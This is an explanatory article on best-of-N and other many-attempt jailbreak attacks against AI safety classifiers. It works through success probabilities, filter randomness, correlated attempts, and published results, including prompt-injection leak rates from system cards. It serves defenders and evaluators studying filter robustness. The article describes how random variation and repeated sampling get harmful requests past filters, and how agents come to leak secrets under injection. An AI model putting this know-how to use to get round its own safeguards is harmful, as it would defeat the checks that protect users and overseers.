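# Many-attempt attacks on a single safety classifier: the chance of success and the costs to each side

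## What is a many-attempt attack on a safety classifier?

A safety classifier, or filter, is a program that reads what a user asks an AI model, what the model answers, or both, and blocks whatever it scores as harmful. Developers run filters alongside large language models (the systems behind chatbots) because a model's own training to refuse dangerous questions sometimes fails. A many-attempt attack exploits the fact that filters sometimes fail too. The attacker starts with one harmful request they want answered and randomly alters it to produce many variants with the same meaning. Each submission of a variant is one attempt, and although most attempts fail, the attacker needs only one to succeed.

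Spam filters face a harmless version of the same problem. A filter that stops 99.9% of spam will probably block every message from someone who sends ten. But a sender who pays almost nothing per message can ignore the failures, send a million, and reach about a thousand inboxes. The operator can't keep making the filter stricter, because it has to judge everyone's email and most of that is legitimate. Each increase in strictness blocks more invoices and family news.

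### What a filter reads and when it blocks

An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer Anthropic used the two together to guard the company's models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look innocent without the question. They also used a probe, a very small classifier that works from the model's internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text). Anthropic's current checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation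 with Opus 5*.

The filter gives a score to whatever it reads, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks. The output filter that Sharma and colleagues built works while the model is still writing. After each token (a word or a piece of one), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer stops there if that estimate passes the threshold. One high score is enough to stop an answer, so a long answer gives the filter many chances to block it, rightly or wrongly. Cunningham and colleagues smoothed their probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token would not block a harmless answer.

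A user whose request is blocked may still get an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that passes a blocked request to a less capable model, which answers instead. The attacker still doesn't get the answer they wanted, and the filter still produces a flag, a recorded rejection that the developer can count.

### Misses and false positives

A filter can make two kinds of error. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines both as conditional probabilities, one for harmful inputs and one for harmless ones. The same definitions carry over to whole exchanges:

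miss rate = P(filter passes the exchange | the exchange is harmful)

false-positive rate = P(filter blocks the exchange | the exchange is harmless)

The two rates have different denominators. Neither gives the share of blocked exchanges that were harmful, because that share also depends on how common harmful exchanges are. On a public service, harmful exchanges are rare.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. Developers tend to decide first how many false positives they will accept. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set the thresholds in their early comparisons so that a filter refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while false positives stayed under set limits. In both cases, the miss rate depends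 on how many ordinary users the developer is willing to turn away.

A better filter can partly avoid the trade-off between catching harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, then rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. Anthropic reported that the new version blocked about 85% fewer biology requests in testing, while still generally flagging harmful material and professional research that could serve harmful ends. The new filter was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, an improvement that moving a threshold can't produce.

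Measured miss rates and false-positive rates vary widely between filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran six filters on 417 plainly worded harmful prompts and 417 harmless prompts on matching topics. LlamaGuard, an openly available filter, missed 4% of the harmful prompts and blocked 6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model used as a filter, missed 1% and blocked 14%. PromptGuard missed none but also blocked every harmless prompt, so a miss rate means little without the false-positive rate. The harmless prompts were hard cases, such as a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, so false-positive rates on everyday traffic would presumably be lower.

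### One request on its way through the system

In a system with a filter at each end, the input filter scores the variant first, and the attempt ends if the score is over the threshold. Otherwise the model receives the variant and either answers or refuses. If it answers, the output filter scores the answer, and the user sees it only if that score is low enough. Xin and colleagues write this path as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt, and count a success only when both filters pass the text and the answer is harmful.

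A hit is an attempt that survives all of this and returns a harmful answer. The hit rate, p, is the probability that one attempt at a given request is a hit. Treating the two filters as one safeguard that either misses or doesn't:

p = P(filter misses) × P(model complies | filter misses)

Multiplying the filter's miss rate by the model's compliance rate, each measured separately, gives the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) only if the two events are independent. Suppose the filter misses 2% of variants and the model, on its own, complies with 10%. If the events are independent, p is 0.2%, or one attempt in 500. If the model complies with every variant the filter misses, p is 2%, or one in 50. If it complies with none of them, p is zero, and the attacker will fail no matter how many attempts they make. The two separate measurements can't show which of these cases is true.

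Sharma and colleagues measured their system layer by layer, and their figures show the correct way to multiply. They took a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme, in which people tried to break the system for money. A model with ordinary safety training and no filter gave harmful answers to about 14% of these prompts. With an input filter the figure fell to 2%, and with both filters to 0.5%. The input filter therefore stopped all but about one in seven of the prompts that would have worked, and the output filter all but about one in four of the rest. The product, 0.14 × 1/7 × 1/4, comes back to 0.5% because each fraction counts only what survived the stage before. (Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16%. Sharma and colleagues suspect that participants had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filters.)

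The tables in Xin and colleagues allow a check on one part of the shortcut, the assumption that a filter's errors at the input and at the output are independent. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the attack called AutoDAN got harmful answers 98% of the time with no filter in place, so hardly any of the outputs were refusals that a filter would rightly pass. LlamaGuard caught 67% of the attack prompts and 81% of the outputs. If its errors were independent, 0.33 × 0.19, or about 6%, would have passed both checks, but 13% did. InjecGuard, another of the six filters, caught 34% of the prompts and 14% of the outputs. Independent errors would have let 57% through, which matches the observed share. Whether the errors are independent evidently depends on the filter and the attack. The miss rate also depends on both. LlamaGuard missed 4% of plainly worded harmful prompts and 33% of AutoDAN's.

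The chances of beating the filter and beating the model can depend on each other in either direction. Xin and colleagues found that two models which resisted most attacks, Llama-2-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, tended to fall to prompts that were also harder for filters to detect. That raises p above the product of the two separate chances. But a disguise that gets a prompt past the filter can also make the model's answer worse, which lowers p. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered a set of graduate-level science questions with 74.2% accuracy when they were asked plainly, but with only 32.3% and 49% accuracy under two disguising attacks. Measuring p therefore requires testing the filter and model together.

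### Two ways to spend many attempts

The attacker considered here has an ordinary user's access. They can submit a great many variants of an attempt and see whether each one was blocked, but they cannot inspect the model's parameters or the filter's score. Real interfaces can show slightly more. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for software developers, specifies that a filter's block comes back with a policy category and a short explanation but no score, while the model's own refusals arrive as normal text. An outsider can therefore often tell which safeguard stopped an attempt.

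Best-of-N is the simpler way to use such access. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) drew random variants of a request independently, so earlier failures did not affect later draws. They submitted each variant to a model and stopped at the first harmful answer or after N attempts. For a given request and system, p is then the same at every attempt, averaged over the random alterations and the randomness in the model's replies. Because p is constant, we can calculate how the chance of at least one hit grows with N. The standard summary over many requests is the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), which is the share of requests with at least one hit in N attempts. Hughes and colleagues mostly tested models' refusals. For Google's Gemini models, they switched off the optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would too.

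Guided search uses earlier rejections to choose the next attempt. The chance of success per attempt can therefore change during the search, rising if the rejections are informative, so a formula that assumes a constant p doesn't apply. If the filter reported its score, the attacker could also see which changes brought an attempt closer to the threshold. Withholding the score removes most of that information, but it has no effect on best-of-N, which never uses the score.

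A many-attempt attack needs a way to recognise success. In an experiment, a grader, either a person or a model, decides whether each answer was harmful, and graders differ in what they accept. Hughes and colleagues counted any answer with information relevant to the request, even an incomplete one, and checked the apparent successes by hand. In their red-teaming programme, Sharma and colleagues required an answer to score at least half as much as an average answer from a model without safeguards. The same answer could succeed under one rule and fail under the other, so success rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. Outside the laboratory, attackers have to grade answers themselves, and one who lacks the expertise to answer the question may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

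### A hit and a universal jailbreak

Each successful attempt in a many-attempt attack gets the attacker one answer. A universal jailbreak is a single method that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in some field. Sharma and colleagues built their defence against universal jailbreaks. They reasoned that a non-expert attempting a dangerous technical process needs help at many steps and can't check the advice, so scattered successes help a non-expert much less than a dependable method does.

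The two standards can give opposite verdicts on the same system. Participants in the programme submitted 113 reports against ten target questions. Nine reports answered more than six of the questions at the half-detail standard, and none answered all ten. The defence therefore failed many times if every hit counts, but produced no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report an intermediate category, the high-risk vulnerability, for an attack that answers more than five of eight questions. Universal jailbreaks can also overlap with best-of-N attacks. The definition in Sharma and colleagues allows automated methods, so a best-of-N attack that succeeded on nearly every request within a practical number of attempts would qualify as a universal jailbreak, even if each attempt was unreliable.

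The ten questions also differed widely in difficulty. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, compared with more than thirty for the easiest. The comparison with spam therefore needs care, because a figure like 99.9% is an average over many messages, whereas p applies to one request. A filter with that average might let through one in fifty variants of one request, so that a few hundred attempts would almost certainly be enough, and still stop every variant of another request, even after a million attempts.

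## How does the chance of success grow with attempts at one request?

If the attempts at a request are independent and share one hit rate, p, a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two both fail with probability (1 − p)², and N all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker succeeds unless every attempt fails:

chance of at least one hit in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this model for each request. They assume that every attempt is a fresh draw of the attacker's text, the model's reply and the grader's verdict. For a hit rate of 0.1%, and for one ten times smaller, the formula gives:

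| Attempts | Chance of a hit, p = 0.1% | Chance of a hit, p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 693 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 4,605 | 99% | 37% |

While the chance of success is small, it is roughly N × p. If a developer cuts p to a tenth, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance, which is why 9.5% appears in both columns. The chance never exceeds N × p, even if the attempts are not independent, so long as each has hit rate p.

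The expected number of attempts up to the first hit, E, is 1/p. The attacker always makes one attempt and has to start again with probability 1 − p, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E. For p = 0.1%, E is 1,000 attempts. The median is the N at which (1 − p)^N equals one half, which is about 0.69/p, or 693 attempts. It is lower than the mean because some attackers need far more attempts than most, which raises the mean. About 37% have no hit after 1,000 attempts, and 5% have none after 3,000. Past failures don't reduce the expected number of attempts remaining, so an attacker who has failed 1,000 times at a known p of 0.1% should still expect to need another 1,000.

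### Where the randomness comes from

The outcome of an attempt can vary because of random changes to the text, randomness in the filter's verdict or randomness in the model's reply. If none of these varies, every attempt has the same outcome, so repeating the request does not raise the chance of success.

Some filters give nearly the same score each time they see the same text. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) reports that OpenAI's moderation filter scored one short text 1,000 times, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.0004. Noise that small can change the verdict only when a text's score is almost exactly at the threshold. For any other text, the probability of passing is in effect either 0 or 1, so repeating the text does not improve its chance of getting past the filter.

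Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, compared repeating a text with varying it. They placed the filter LlamaGuard-3 in front of a small open model and made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. When they sent the same disguised text 100 times for each request, ten requests passed the filter every time, 86 never passed, and four passed only some of the time. When they sent 100 different variants of each request, only 2.6% of attempts passed, compared with 13.2% for repeated texts. But 53 of the requests passed at least once, compared with 14, because each new text gave the filter another chance to make a mistake.

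Of the 53 requests that got past the filter in varied form, only 16 led to a harmful answer. The model's own randomness can affect whether a request that passes the filter gets a harmful answer, so it can help even an attacker who never changes the text. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, and a parameter called temperature sets how much. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable word. When Zhang and colleagues put a different filter, WildGuard, in front of the model and ran the model at temperature 1, the filter passed 60 of the 100 repeated texts. Only one of those produced a harmful answer on nearly every attempt, while 57 did so on some attempts and not on others. This variation came from the model, because the filter in effect made one decision per request.

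Randomly varying a request can raise the chance of success even when the system always gives the same answer to the same text. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested models that always chose the most probable word, so repeating a text would have returned the same answer. With 25 random variants per request, success rates on three families of safety-trained models rose by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points. The models had no separate filter, but the same reasoning applies to a deterministic filter.

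Hughes and colleagues compared the two sources, again on models' refusals. Over 500 attempts at temperature 1, varied texts got past refusals on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the same text did, on the three models they highlighted. At temperature 0, repeating the same text barely improved on a single attempt. Varied texts still worked at temperature 0, but their success rates were 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1.

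They also took texts that had already succeeded and sent each one another 100 times. At temperature 1, these texts worked again only about 30% of the time on average. At temperature 0, they mostly worked either every time or never, with a little variation caused by how the companies' servers carry out the arithmetic. An attacker who succeeds once has therefore often been lucky with a text that has a better than average chance of working, and can't assume that it works reliably.

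### Fixed and randomised filters

Adding randomness to a filter may help an attacker, because resubmitting a text is useless if the verdict never changes. Suppose two filters each catch 90% of harmful texts. Filter A always catches the same 90%, while filter B has a 90% chance of catching any text, drawn afresh on each submission. The filters would score the same on a test that submits each text once, but an attacker who sends each text 50 times would get 10% of the texts past filter A and 99.5% past filter B.

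Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made this argument about image classifiers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They named the effect the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a randomised classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N, which shrinks as N grows. If the randomness is fixed, p is 0 or 1 for any one image, so p^N stays the same however large N gets.

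Their experiment used randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to several copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and grouped the results into votes to find the probability that the defence would misclassify each image on one submission. They compared this defence with a version that used the same noise every time. The fixed version's accuracy stayed level however often the attacker resubmitted an image, while the randomised version's accuracy fell below it. This happened at every number of copies per vote they tried, including the 100 that the defence's inventors had used.

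Fixing the noise might weaken a defence in some other way, so Lucas and colleagues attacked three defences, in both fixed and randomised form, with full knowledge of how they worked. For randomised smoothing, the two forms performed alike once the vote used about five copies, and for a defence based on energy models they were nearly identical throughout. The third defence, DiffPure, cleans an image by adding noise and then removing it. Its accuracy under attack was 88% in its original form but only 67% with fixed noise. Lucas and colleagues stress that the fixed version retained most of the protection, but a loss of 21 points is hard to reconcile with their general claim that randomness is unnecessary. Their claim is better supported by the finding that alternating between two fixed noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three restored it fully. With three patterns, an attacker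 who repeats an image can get at most three different verdicts. Fixing the noise also voids the mathematical guarantee of robustness that randomised smoothing normally provides.

The paper doesn't seem to have drawn a direct reply, but *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) had already argued for the other side. It treated attack and defence as a game and argued that some randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Its randomised defence kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack, against 42% for a standard method. The two positions are partly compatible, because accuracy is an average over single classifications, and a classifier with the better average can still be beaten by an attacker who submits the same image fifty times. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*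 (2018) points out that a randomised classifier has no fixed set of inputs that beat it, so an evaluator has to count success for each submission rather than for each input.

Randomness can also confuse an attacker who tries to learn from the filter's verdicts. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) reports simulations in which a randomised defender misled an attacker who trusted every verdict. The benefit shrank once the attacker allowed for the noise, and randomness has no such benefit against best-of-N.

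The evidence above concerns other kinds of classifier. The closest evidence about language models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared two defences that use a language model to judge whether a request is harmful. In SAGE, the model under attack judges the request and answers it in a single reply, so each attempt produces a new verdict as well as a new answer. In SelfDefend, a separate model judges the request at temperature 0, so the verdict on a given text is fixed. For each request, they sent one disguised text 100 times, first with the attacked model at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0. The table gives the number of requests, out of 100, that produced at least one hit.

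| Attacked model | No defence, temperature 1 → 0 | SAGE, 1 → 0 | SelfDefend, 1 → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Removing the randomness made SAGE much harder to beat, and for the three smaller models the change was far greater than random variation in the answers would explain. SelfDefend changed much less. For the 70B model, the gap between the defences was too small to rule out chance. Lowering the temperature also changes how a model behaves in general, so the comparison needs the column with no defence. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the filter separate from the model and making its verdict deterministic, but they didn't measure how much delay a separate filter would add or how many harmless requests it would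 block.

The Gemma row also illustrates filters A and B. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts on that model, and LlamaGuard-3 by itself stopped 95.6%. Yet SAGE let at least one attempt through on 12 requests, and LlamaGuard-3 did so on 10. LlamaGuard-3 had more than 400 failures, but they were concentrated on a few requests, while SAGE's failures, about 23 in all, were spread across its 12.

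A developer who wants some randomness can make the random choices the same each time the classifier sees the same text. *ADS-C* (2026) describes a way to stop outsiders from copying a classifier through its answers. The method draws its random choices from a fixed seed for each input, so a repeated question always gets the same answer. A safety filter that did this would also repeat its mistakes, so a harmless question blocked by chance would stay blocked however often the user asked it, and a harmful text that got through once would keep getting through.

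Making a filter perfectly deterministic stops only attacks that rely on repeating the same input. The attacker in Lucas and colleagues' experiment resubmits the same image, but a best-of-N attacker sends new variants, and the filter has to judge each one for the first time.

### Attempts that share a verdict

Different texts don't always give the attacker independent chances. Suppose an attacker draws 1,000 variants of a request, but the filter treats them as 20 groups of 50, so that all the variants in a group pass or fail together. If each group passes independently with probability 1%, and the model answers whatever passes, each variant has a hit rate of 1%. The chance of at least one hit is then 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. Treating all 1,000 variants as independent would give 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%.

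The expected number of variants that would pass is ten in both cases. When variants pass independently, almost every attacker gets some that work. When they pass or fail together in groups of 50, most attackers get none and a few get far more than they need. Measuring the average hit rate over many attempts can't distinguish the two cases.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack's strength depends on the number of independent tests of the filter's boundary, not on N itself. They compared altering a request's spelling with altering its wording, using a median of 100 different texts per request for each method. One method got 93 of 100 requests past WildGuard and 53 past LlamaGuard-3. The other got 67 past WildGuard and 86 past LlamaGuard-3. Since the number of different texts was the same, the results depended on whether the particular filter reacts to the kind of change made.

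A defender wants the groups to be as large as possible, ideally with all variants of a request sharing one verdict. Zhang and colleagues tried to do this by standardising capital letters, spacing and special characters before the text reached the filter, but every request still had 100 different variants afterwards. Without a filter, this step raised the model's rate of harmful answers on single attempts from 11.3% to 15.0%, apparently because the cleaned-up text was easier for the model to read.

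Dependence between attempts can also invalidate an experiment. Zhang and colleagues discovered that some of their earlier runs had sent one fixed text to a model at temperature 0, so the hundred attempts were one attempt repeated a hundred times. Every stored answer looked normal. They reran the experiments at temperature 1 and now recommend counting how many different answers each request receives. A low count may indicate a fault but doesn't prove one, since a filter that blocks everything returns the same refusal every time.

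### When p is zero or changes

For any p above zero, the chance of success given by the formula approaches 100% as N grows, but if p is zero, it stays at zero. A filter that blocks every variant of some requests therefore limits the share of requests an attacker can break. If three requests in ten have p = 0, no number of attempts will break more than seven in ten. Feng and colleagues leave this case out, because their model gives every request a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues found so many requests with no hits in 100 attempts that they added a group with p = 0 when they fitted the model to their data, but the fit was still poor.

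More attempts can lower the plausible upper limit on p, but no experiment can confirm that p is exactly zero. A request with p = 0.1% has a 90% chance of surviving 100 attempts, so it will usually look unbreakable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attackers could trick a model into revealing secrets placed in its instructions. No secrets got past an output check written in ordinary program code in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent, a p of 0.01% would still have produced that result about 22% of the time. A better reason to think p might be zero here is that a program can search for the exact text of a known secret, whereas a safety filter has no such fixed string to look for.

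The hit rate can also change during an attack. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt is a hit, p₂ the chance that the second is a hit given that the first failed, and so on. Then

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

This version is exact even when the attempts depend on one another. In the example with 20 groups, each rejection lowers the chance that a remaining attempt succeeds, because the other attempts in that group are certain to fail.

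If the developer updates the filter halfway through 1,000 attempts and p falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the attacker's overall chance of success is 42% instead of 63%. If the attacker learns, so that p starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success within 500 attempts is 96%, compared with 39% at a constant rate. Both examples assume that p changes at regular intervals, and real changes would be less regular.

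The prompt-injection experiment used an attacker of this kind, a language model that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds in response to the defender's answers. Across nine defence set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. These results don't show how much the attacker gained by learning, because even an attacker who learned nothing would have had many chances over hundreds of rounds.

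## What did the best-of-N experiments measure?

The main best-of-N experiment measured how often models' own refusals failed, mostly with no filter in front of the models. Hughes and colleagues released the paper in December 2024 and published it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests. For each request, they randomly changed individual characters while keeping the text readable to a person, and sent up to 10,000 variants to each model at temperature 1. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did the first round of grading.

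"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once in plain form. With 100 variants per request, the success rate (ASR@100) was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 50% at 100 attempts to 89% at 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most resistant and answered none of the plain requests, but within 10,000 attempts it gave a harmful answer to half of them. On most models, the success rate kept rising with the number of attempts (N), roughly following a power law.

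Hits tended to come earlier on the Claude and GPT models than on the Gemini models. Of the requests that eventually produced a hit, 53% to 71% did so within 100 attempts on the Claude and GPT models, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. A test that stopped at 100 attempts would therefore have missed most of these requests on the Gemini models, but fewer than half on the Claude and GPT models.

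Hughes and colleagues also attacked a Llama model protected by circuit breakers, a training method meant to interrupt the model's internal processing when harmful content begins to form. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for a Llama model of the same size without them. The method also worked with images and audio. With 7,200 attempts per request, random changes to pictures of the request succeeded on 25% to 88% of requests across six models, and changes to spoken recordings succeeded on 59% to 87% across four models.

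The success rates for fewer than 10,000 attempts are probably somewhat too high. Hughes and colleagues ran the attack once per request, stopping at the first success, and estimated the rates for fewer attempts by shuffling each request's record of attempts. Suppose a request first succeeded on attempt 1,000. After shuffling, that success has a 10% chance of landing among the first 100 attempts, so the request adds a tenth of a success to ASR@100, even though the first 100 attempts all failed. A request that succeeded within the first 100 attempts counts in full with or without shuffling, so shuffling can only raise the estimate. The results at 10,000 attempts don't have this problem, because they use the whole record.

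### Altered texts and repeated texts

In the comparison described earlier with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered texts succeeded on 24% of requests, and 500 plain repeats succeeded on about 7%. Most of the gain on that model therefore came from altering the text, but repetition also helped, since asking once had never worked.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, also found that a model that first refuses a request can give an unsafe answer when sampled repeatedly. They tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They think these models' safety training makes harmful answers less likely but still possible.

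Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the success rate of altered texts most on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most resistant model, from 50% to about 22%. More than half of the attack's success on that model therefore depended on randomness in the model's replies, even though every text was different.

These comparisons don't show why altered text works. Random changes might make a request easier to get past the model on average, or they might leave the average about the same but widen the spread of outcomes, so that a few variants get through. Hughes and colleagues favour the second explanation. They found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request, and models shown a set of successful texts and a set of failures failed to identify what distinguished them. That evidence fits their explanation but doesn't rule out the first, and both could be true.

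If altered text is easier to get past the safeguard, a developer might fix most of the problem by training on altered text. If the attacks succeed because verdicts vary between slightly different texts, the developer has the harder task of making thousands of those texts produce the same verdict.

Random changes can help an attacker with far fewer than 10,000 attempts. Vega and colleagues tested 17 models on 450 requests across 45 categories of harm, in the experiment described earlier with 25 variants per request. The attacker's gains were about as large on models with no explicit safety training (up to about 11 to 20 percentage points) as on those with it. Larger models tended to be safer, and heavily compressed versions, which store each parameter less precisely to save memory, tended to be less safe.

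Vega and colleagues counted a request as a success only when the share of harmful answers among the 25 passed a threshold, which they set with the help of human judgements. Counting every request with at least one answer graded harmful would have produced many false successes, because an automatic grader that makes occasional mistakes has 25 chances to make one on each request. Their success rate is therefore not quite ASR@25, and their figures can't be placed on the same curve as those from Hughes and colleagues.

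### From refusals to filters

Hughes and colleagues left tests of input and output classifiers to future work. The closest they came to testing a filtered system was Cygnet, a commercial product from the security company Gray Swan that combines circuit breakers with other defences. After they adjusted the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation), the attack succeeded on 67% of requests. Because Gray Swan hasn't disclosed the other defences, this result can't be attributed to the failure of a filter.

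The formula for repeated attempts also applies to a system with a filter, but these success rates don't. The 78% rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't show how often the same attack would succeed with a filter, because a filter can block variants that the model would have answered.

Which requests are most vulnerable may also depend on the defence. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. For most pairs of models the rank correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means an identical order, so a request that was hard on one model was usually hard on another. The correlations with the circuit-breaker model, which has a different kind of defence, were only 0.3 to 0.5, so a separate filter would probably change the order too.

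Random spelling changes may also help less against a filter that checks the answer, because a garbled request can still get an answer in ordinary English, with the harmful content undisguised. But many of the harmful answers that Hughes and colleagues collected for another experiment had kept the odd formatting of the requests, and the researchers had to clean up the text.

In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested an input filter on texts that best-of-N had already found. The filter uses a language model to check a prompt for danger or manipulation, and repeats the evaluation until the rating is stable. It blocked all of the successful texts from the original experiment and 99.8% of those from their own replication. A small Llama model did almost as well as Claude as the evaluator. A model can evidently recognise a disguised request as dangerous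 even when models of the same kind sometimes answer it.

This test reused texts that had already succeeded against models without the filter, and nobody then drew thousands of new variants against the combined system. But because best-of-N doesn't adapt to the filter, the result still estimates the share of otherwise successful variants that the filter would miss. Suppose a model answers 1% of the variants of some request, so that 10,000 attempts are practically certain to include a success. If the filter independently misses 0.2% of the variants that the model would answer, p falls to 0.002%, and the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts falls to 18%.

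That calculation assumes the misses are spread evenly over all requests. If they were concentrated on a few requests, as LlamaGuard-3's were, the filter could be much weaker on those and much stronger on the rest.

The runs by Zhang and colleagues against LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard come closest to a fresh best-of-N attack on a dedicated filter. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) used best-of-N as a baseline against a safety classifier and found that it did much worse than a guided search. Best-of-N results are therefore a poor upper limit on what a capable attacker could do to a filter.

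Developers can also train a filter to cope with random changes. In *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023) reported that small amounts of randomness could cause errors in the filters available at the time. They built their own filter, Adversarial Prompt Shield, from a language model with 66 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They added random words and punctuation to its training conversations, which requires far fewer resources than producing text optimised to fool a model.

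Their filter reduced the success rate of adversarial attacks by up to 60%. They mainly studied optimised attack text rather than repeated random variants, so the figure doesn't give a success rate for best-of-N. If p for a given request did fall by 60%, the attacker would need two and a half times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a modest obstacle to someone who can make thousands of attempts, even though the reduction looks impressive in a test that allows only one.

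### Results from newer models

Hughes and colleagues attacked models that were current in 2024. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, best-of-N could also beat OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes new runs of about 10,000 attempts on medium-sized open-weight models. These attacks again got harmful answers to most requests. The researchers lacked the computing power to repeat the experiment on leading models, and nobody else seems to have published a comparable run on the leading closed models of 2026.

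Developers' own reports give success rates at several numbers of attempts, but for a different attack, prompt injection. The attacker, who usually isn't the person using the AI agent, hides instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping the agent will follow them and take an action such as sending out private data. These figures can show how quickly risk grows with the number of attempts on recent models, but they don't measure how often a safety filter would miss a harmful request.

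Anthropic included such results in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model). The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a collection of strong attacks assembled by Gray Swan had success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. VentureBeat reported figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Anthropic compared several companies' models in its July system card for Opus 5. The last column below shows what the formula would predict if every test scenario had the same hit rate.

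| Model and test | One attempt | Many attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's collection | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10% (200) | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 20.0% (15) | 38% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | 3.0% |

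(The Opus 4.5 coding figures are for the model with extended thinking. All the Claude figures leave out the additional safeguards that Anthropic offers, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some protection through its public interface.)

In every row the chance of success grew many times over, but by less than the formula predicts. The attackers in the coding and graphical-interface tests could refine their attacks as they went, which should have raised their success rate above the formula's prediction. The most likely explanation is that successful attacks are again concentrated, this time on a few weak scenarios.

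The Opus 5 system card reports an extreme case of success rates varying between tasks. An attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. With extended thinking on, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, all on one task. The observed success rate was therefore about 7.5% on that task and zero on the other 13, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the rate on any task.

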